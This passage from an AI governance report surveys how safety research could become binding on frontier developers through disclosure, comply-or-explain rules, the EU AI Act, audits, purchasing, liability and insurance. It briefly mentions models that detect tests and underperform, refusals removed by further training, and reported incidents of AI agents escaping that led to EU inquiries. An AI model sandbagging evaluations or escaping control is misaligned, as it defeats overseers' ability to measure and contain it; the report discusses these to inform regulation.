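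No public figures yet show how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. In February the state had published contact details for reports but no official reporting system, and its first annual figures are not due until 2027. In the cases so far, outsiders have used published documents to accuse a company, but none of these cases shows a company adopting a safety method because of the law.

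### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building and releasing their models, including training data, computing power and safety. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers designed a new set of indicators and contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports on six others. The researchers then scored all 13 and let the companies respond before finalizing the results.

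The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and the 2024 edition included only companies that had agreed to prepare reports. Companies that decline to take part probably disclose less, so including them would have lowered the average even if no company had become more secretive.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and Writer and AI21 Labs also did well. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than the public does. Scoring finished in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so the 2025 results provide a baseline for judging whether the law makes companies more open, but they cannot show whether greater openness makes models safer.

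### What happened with pollution and car crashes

The Toxics Release Inventory is the American pollution register that King and Lenox used to study the chemical industry. Congress created it in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster. Plants must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but the law that created the register does not require them to release less. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the originally listed chemicals fell by almost half.

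Some evidence suggests that publicity contributed. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies in the first published data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

But the whole fall cannot be attributed to publicity, because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and many plants would have had to cut pollution anyway. There are also no comparable figures from before the register began, so nobody can check whether releases were already falling.

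Some of the reported reduction may not have happened. Plants can stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount, even if they still release some of it. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent reduction in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with air monitor readings, which did not always show the large cuts that companies had reported. AI developers also report on themselves, so a disclosure law would need occasional outside measurements to check their reports.

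Crash-test ratings provide cleaner evidence. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. No law required cars to pass, but carmakers strengthened the structure around the driver and changed their airbags, and ratings improved.

In 2016 the institute ran the same crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a "good" rating on the driver's side. Only one would have earned that rating on the passenger side. Both sides of a car have the same manufacturer, buyers and legal requirements, so the passenger side roughly shows what carmakers would have done without a published rating. When the institute began rating the passenger side the following year, ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned "good", although these were different models.

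The ratings also reflect what happens on real roads. Charles Farmer (2005) found that in head-on collisions between cars rated "good" and "poor" in an older frontal test, drivers of the "good" cars were 74% less likely to die. AI evaluations have no comparable record yet. Researchers have not shown, for example, how much real harm an extra hour of resistance to jailbreaks prevents.

Carmakers' neglect of the passenger side suggests that AI developers would also improve mainly what a published test measures. A public institute could reduce this problem by changing some of its tests each year without warning.

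### Making developers explain what they leave out

A "comply or explain" rule would create a closer link to research than SB 53 does. Developers would have to state whether they use each method on a published list and, if not, explain why. They could still reject every method, so the rule would remain a disclosure mandate. The idea comes from British company law. In 1992, a committee led by Adrian Cadbury proposed that listed companies explain any departure from a code on how to run their boards.

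Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and decides not to use the method *Deep Ignorance* tested, which is filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. Its entry might read as follows.

| Question | The developer's answer |
|---|---|
| Do you use this method? | No. |
| Why not? | Our filter also removed 4% of ordinary medical papers. Accuracy on medical questions fell from 81% to 77%. |
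| What do you do instead? | We train the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. |
| How well does that work? | An outside tester removed the refusals with 300 steps of further training. |
| What would change your decision? | A filter that removes less than 1% of ordinary medical papers. |
| When will you review it? | Before our next release, or within six months. |

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, so the developer's alternative looks much weaker by comparison. A hospital might still prefer the more accurate model, while a legislator might worry that anyone could download it. A public funder would learn from the disclosure that a more precise filter could persuade at least one developer to filter, which is more useful than learning that the developer "takes biosecurity seriously".

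The explanation could also be useless if, for example, the developer wrote only that it had considered filtering and found other measures more appropriate. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 large British companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance with the company code rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative explanations. An AI law could reduce the number of such explanations by requiring a measured cost and a test of the alternative, and by letting a regulator return entries that lacked either. The regulator would not have to decide whether the developer had made the right choice.

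Under SB 53, a company can avoid committing to a method by leaving it out of its framework. A comply-or-explain rule would require the company to address every method on the list, though it could legally decline to adopt them. For a few methods, disclosing that a safeguard is missing could help an attacker, so companies might report those entries only to the regulator.

The list would have to be short, because a developer cannot sensibly respond to every safety paper. A public institute could limit it to perhaps 20 methods that independent teams had reproduced on fairly large models, and publish the cost of running each one. Companies would have an incentive to lobby against expensive methods, so the institute would need to explain each choice. It would also have to remove outdated methods, or developers would waste time explaining why they no longer used them.

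If a law required developers to disclose which safety methods they use from a public list, researchers could also test whether disclosure leads developers to adopt those methods. They could compare methods that barely qualified for the list with methods that narrowly missed it. If both groups had similar costs and supporting evidence, but developers adopted the listed methods much faster over the next two years, the list would probably be the reason.

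## Compliance rules, audits, purchasing and liability

Unlike a comply-or-explain rule, a compliance mandate can require a developer to use a particular method, but a better method may appear within months. A state-of-the-art clause deals with this by tying the duty to the best methods currently known.

### How American pollution law turns research into a duty

The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires American factories to cut water pollution as far as the "best available technology economically achievable" allows. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides which technology meets that description for each industry. Its staff survey plants, sample their waste water, compare treatment methods and estimate the costs. They then propose a numerical limit, take comments and issue a final rule. Permit writers, mostly in state governments, put the limit into each factory's permit, which lasts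 up to five years. The factory can use any method that meets the limit.

A better treatment method therefore becomes mandatory only after the EPA revises the rule, which can take decades. The agency set limits for power stations in 1982 and did not update them until 2015. Even then, it kept settling ponds, the 1982 technology, as the best available for some kinds of wastewater. A federal appeals court threw out that part of the rule in 2019.

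The law on toxic air pollution relies less on the agency's judgement. It sets the minimum standard for existing plants at the average performance of the best 12% of them, or of the best five if the industry has fewer than 30. A similar rule would work badly for frontier AI. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for the most capable models expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, so the best five would make up at least a third of the industry. A public research result that no developer had used yet would not raise the standard.

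These rules affect inventors differently. A company that sells treatment equipment gains customers when its product becomes the standard. A factory owner who discovers a better but more expensive method may have to install it, and so has a reason to keep quiet. A frontier developer would have the same reason if regulators could use its published safety research to raise its own obligations, while public researchers do not.

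Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell (2005) studied scrubbers that remove sulphur dioxide from power station smoke. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, they found that regulation, and the expectation of it, stimulated more invention than public research spending did. This supports the view that research money achieves more when a rule creates demand for the results, although a study of one technology is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

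The wording of the rule also matters. Until 1990, new coal-fired power stations had to remove a set share of their sulphur, up to 90%. David Popp (2003) found that inventors then made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly more effective. After Congress introduced tradable pollution permits, which rewarded plants for every extra tonne removed, new inventions also made scrubbers more effective. A law requiring AI safeguards to pass one fixed test might make passing cheaper without making the safeguards stronger.

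### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act also has a state-of-the-art clause. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Systemic risk roughly means a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

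The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that developers of general-purpose AI models accept as the best at the time.

A better test from public research could be state of the art even if every developer ignored it, but it could not become best practice. Under SB 53, developers can therefore keep a new method outside the law by not using it.

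The code requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attack. The safeguards themselves have to be "appropriate", which can mean the lower standard of best practice. According to the introduction, though, appropriate measures will often require the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A public institute that invents a better test therefore has a firmer legal basis for expecting developers to use it than one that invents a better safeguard.

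There is no official list of state-of-the-art methods, so each developer first judges which methods qualify, and the Commission's AI Office can disagree. The code makes it harder for developers to claim ignorance. It lists literature reviews as one way to gather information about risks. When developers identify risks, they must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel, and other bodies the office endorses, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British and American institutes helped to found that network.

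The code could turn a research result into a duty much faster than American water law does. A developer must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must also review its safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has good reason to think the framework no longer works. A serious near miss with a similar model, even another company's, can count as such a reason.

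Developers must normally also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. They must give evaluators enough information and access, including, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If UK AISI had tested GPT-5.5 on these terms, OpenAI would have found it harder to defend supplying a misconfigured version of the final safeguards.

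Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. Signing makes compliance easier to show, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

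### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand information, gain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, far more than the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

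In principle, the European Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its AI Office talks with a company about the company's practices, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These dialogues began a year before the powers took effect.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

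The Commission became more forceful after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

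The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. The Commission had not fined anyone, and a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information".

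The companies may argue that the Act does not cover models they are still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers take this view. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission can cite Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale. Whether the Act covers models in testing matters to public researchers because many of their most useful findings concern models that are not yet on sale.

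The Act has given developers a legal reason to use outside evaluators, but there is no public evidence yet that it has made any developer adopt a particular research result.

### American audits and reviews before release

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Whether these audits lead developers to adopt new research will depend on the standard auditors use. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, a developer with a weak framework can pass without adopting anything new. If they also check whether its tests match the best published ones, each audit gives the developer a reason to update its tests.

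Two California measures from September 2026 deal with those who check AI. SB 813 takes up the idea, promoted by Fathom, of state-approved private verifiers. AB 1405 concerns the registration and conduct of AI auditors.

An experiment in India suggests that the way auditors get their work strongly affects what they report. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors at random to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, each AI company hires its own auditor.

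The American AI Security Act would go further than an audit by letting the government delay a release. Gottheimer and a Republican, Mike Lawler, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Before releasing or substantially modifying a covered model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to check whether the model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, MeriTalk reports.

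Under this bill, a developer could have to change a model because of a government test, even if it disagreed with the result. The main drawback for research would be secrecy. If the NSA found a flaw and kept the details classified, other developers and university scientists could not learn from it.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The emergency power would be useful in a crisis, but a better safeguard test would rarely reveal a danger imminent enough to justify using it.

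Neither bill had become law by December 2026. Gottheimer's was with two House committees. Both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

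Lori Trahan, the Democrat who worked on the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was reportedly rewriting it and might proceed without him. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict, and would add audits of companies that use AI to build new models. An earlier draft framework by Trahan and Obernolte would have overridden many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

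### Purchasing, liability and insurance

Governments can also make it expensive to neglect safety without telling developers which method to use, for example by refusing to buy systems that fail a test. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers to propose a new encryption method, and researchers around the world spent years trying to break the candidates. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, won in 2000. Their method became the standard for federal agencies in 2002, and companies also built it into ordinary products. Purchasing rules helped it spread, but it was also adopted because it was free, fast and secure.

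Accredited laboratories test encryption products before federal agencies can rely on them, and changing a product can require new tests. The drawback is that a seller may have to choose between the certified version and the version with the latest repair. AI models change much more often, so a purchasing rule for AI would need a test that a laboratory can repeat in days.

A purchasing condition works only on companies that want the contract. A frontier developer that earns most of its money from private customers could decide that a government order was not worth an expensive safeguard. The condition also has to concern safety, unlike the one in Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices whatever their test results.

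Liability law makes a company pay for harm that it should have prevented. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. With working radios, the crews could have heard the weather warnings, but neither tug had one. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable. He wrote that there are precautions so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". An AI developer could lose a similar case if it had ignored a cheap and well-known safety method, even if its rivals had ignored it too.

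Hand later expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A company is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Research can affect both sides. A cheaper safeguard lowers *B*, and a published test that reveals a danger makes it harder for a company to claim that it thought *P* was small. In the earlier example of a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and prevents $200 million of harm to others, a developer that left it out would probably be negligent.

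A victim also has to prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, which may take years and require documents that only the developer holds. Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Two proposals in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of AI hacking sue developers and operators. They would make it easier to bring a case, but would not help victims collect from a company that cannot pay.

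Insurance can help with that problem, but an insured company has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover those who ignore safety standards, and pay for safety research. But they have sometimes sold cover too cheaply to win customers, and encouraged box-ticking. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

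Trout thinks developers spend too little on safety research because they pay for it in advance while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a $100 million project would cut the expected claims against each of five developers by $30 million. None of the five would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all five would save $150 million, so it would fund the project. If five competing insurers each covered one developer, each would save only $30 million and would wait for another to pay.

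For this reason Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. The law would require frontier developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks and bar them from using a "pure captive", an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. Trout expects insurance to do most good where a disaster would hurt people who are not the developers' customers, which is also where the market gives developers least reason to be careful. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires it.

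American car insurers share the cost another way, by jointly funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its crash tests. They pay claims every day, so they can soon see whether a design is safer. But an insurer of AI catastrophes might collect premiums for 20 years without a large claim, and would have to rely on tests and expert judgement to set its prices.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

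Many of these tools mainly affect businesses that build products from a developer's model. For example, a hospital can require its chatbot vendor to supply a safe product, and a patient can sue that vendor. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that regulating only these businesses can make the final product less safe.

In their simplest model, a developer brings a general-purpose model to safety level *b*₀. A specialist firm then adapts it for one use and raises the level to *b*₁. Customers pay *r* for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share *δ* of the revenue and the specialist receives the rest, so their profits are

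developer: *δ* × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₀ × *b*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*) × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₁ × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)².

The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each company. As an illustration, suppose that *r* is 4, the companies share revenue equally, and both constants are 1. Each company then earns 2 for every unit of final safety. Adding *x* units costs *x*², so the next small amount costs 2*x* per unit, and each company stops when *x* reaches 1.

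| Rule | Developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Final product must reach 1.8, specialist responsible | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| Developer's model must reach 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.40 |
| Developer's model must reach 1.2 and final product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

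A requirement of 1.8 leads the developer to stop paying for safety, even though the product already reaches 2. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 regardless, so it leaves all the work to the specialist. In this example, any requirement between 1.5 and 2 has this effect. A lower one changes nothing, while one slightly above 2 makes the product safer but leaves the specialist with almost no profit.

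Rules that apply to both companies can leave both better off. Each company's safety work also raises the other's revenue, so without a rule each does less than would be best for the two together. When both have to do more, each can count on the other to do its part. In an example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a rule for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe, while rules for all the companies avoided this.

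The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that a regulator can measure safety as a single number, and that companies obey the rules. It therefore fits a chatbot that gives medical advice better than one that could help a terrorist. Laufer and colleagues expect a weak rule to backfire when the developer would have done some safety work anyway and the specialist was making a profit, a common situation.

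The EU's rules currently resemble the third row. Its duties for developers are in force, but it has moved the duties for high-risk uses, such as systems that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the United States, conditions that hospitals or public agencies set for their suppliers could create the second row, unless a federal law also covers the developers.

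### Objections to binding rules

A state-of-the-art clause requires only the best available method, which may still be weak. Critics say that the science of AI safety is too young for law, and UK AISI itself thinks that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, but a weak test is usually better than none. The main danger is that people will treat a pass as proof of safety. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by requiring developers to run the best tests and act on bad results, without promising any protection to those that pass.

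The history of the power station limits supports the worry that laws stop methods from changing. The EU's definition, however, can change with the research, and the chairs who drafted the code wanted regular updates, guidance from the AI Office between updates and, in very rare cases, emergency changes with immediate effect. This flexibility creates uncertainty, since a developer may not know which recent papers it has to follow. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with this uncertainty. That is reasonable for companies with large legal departments, but it would help smaller ones if the AI Office published and dated a list of accepted methods.

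Companies may also design products specifically to pass tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, even if nobody at the company intends this. The EU's code requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce this risk, so research on detecting such behaviour could have a direct legal use. Secret tests and checks on models already in use would help with both problems.

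A shortage of expertise may be the most serious practical problem. The research group Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office can also call on a panel of scientists that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In America, a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to make CAISI permanent by law, with $20 million a year. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that insufficient.

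Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules. Regulators can also borrow expertise from public research institutes. If UK AISI publishes a test with clear instructions and results for several models, an official elsewhere can use it instead of inventing one. Public research can therefore help make a rule work even if no developer would have adopted the research voluntarily.

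A developer could not avoid the AI Act by moving its head office, because the Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer is based. It would have to give up European customers. It can still hold back particular products, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Political pressure may matter more than relocation, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety chapter could influence what people expect of developers worldwide.

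### One research result under each tool

Suppose a public institute publishes a new test of safeguards against misuse in January 2027. The test finds weaknesses in two days that took experts two weeks to find with the best earlier method, and independent teams confirm the result. A frontier developer plans to release a new model in June and has not used the test.

| Tool | Who must act | By when | Who checks | What failure costs |
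|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, if the test counts as state of the art | Before the June release in the EU | The EU's AI Office | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, or in extreme cases a recall |
| Fixed standard, as in the Clean Water Act | The regulator, then the developer | Possibly years later, after a new rule | The regulator | A fine |
| Annual audit, as in Illinois's SB 315 | The developer and its auditor | From 2028 | The auditor, if it knows about the test | At first, a critical audit |
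| American AI Security Act, if passed | The NSA, which could run the test itself | Within 30 days, or 60 with an extension | The NSA | A delayed release |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | The developer, and the commerce secretary in an emergency | No fixed date for adopting a new test | Independent auditors | Suspension, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Purchasing condition | The agency that writes the contract, then the developer | The next contract | The agency or a laboratory | The contract |
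| Liability | Nobody, until the model harms someone | Often years after the harm | A court | Damages, up to what the company can pay |
| Insurance | The insurer, then the developer | The next renewal, usually within a year | The insurer | A higher premium, or no cover |
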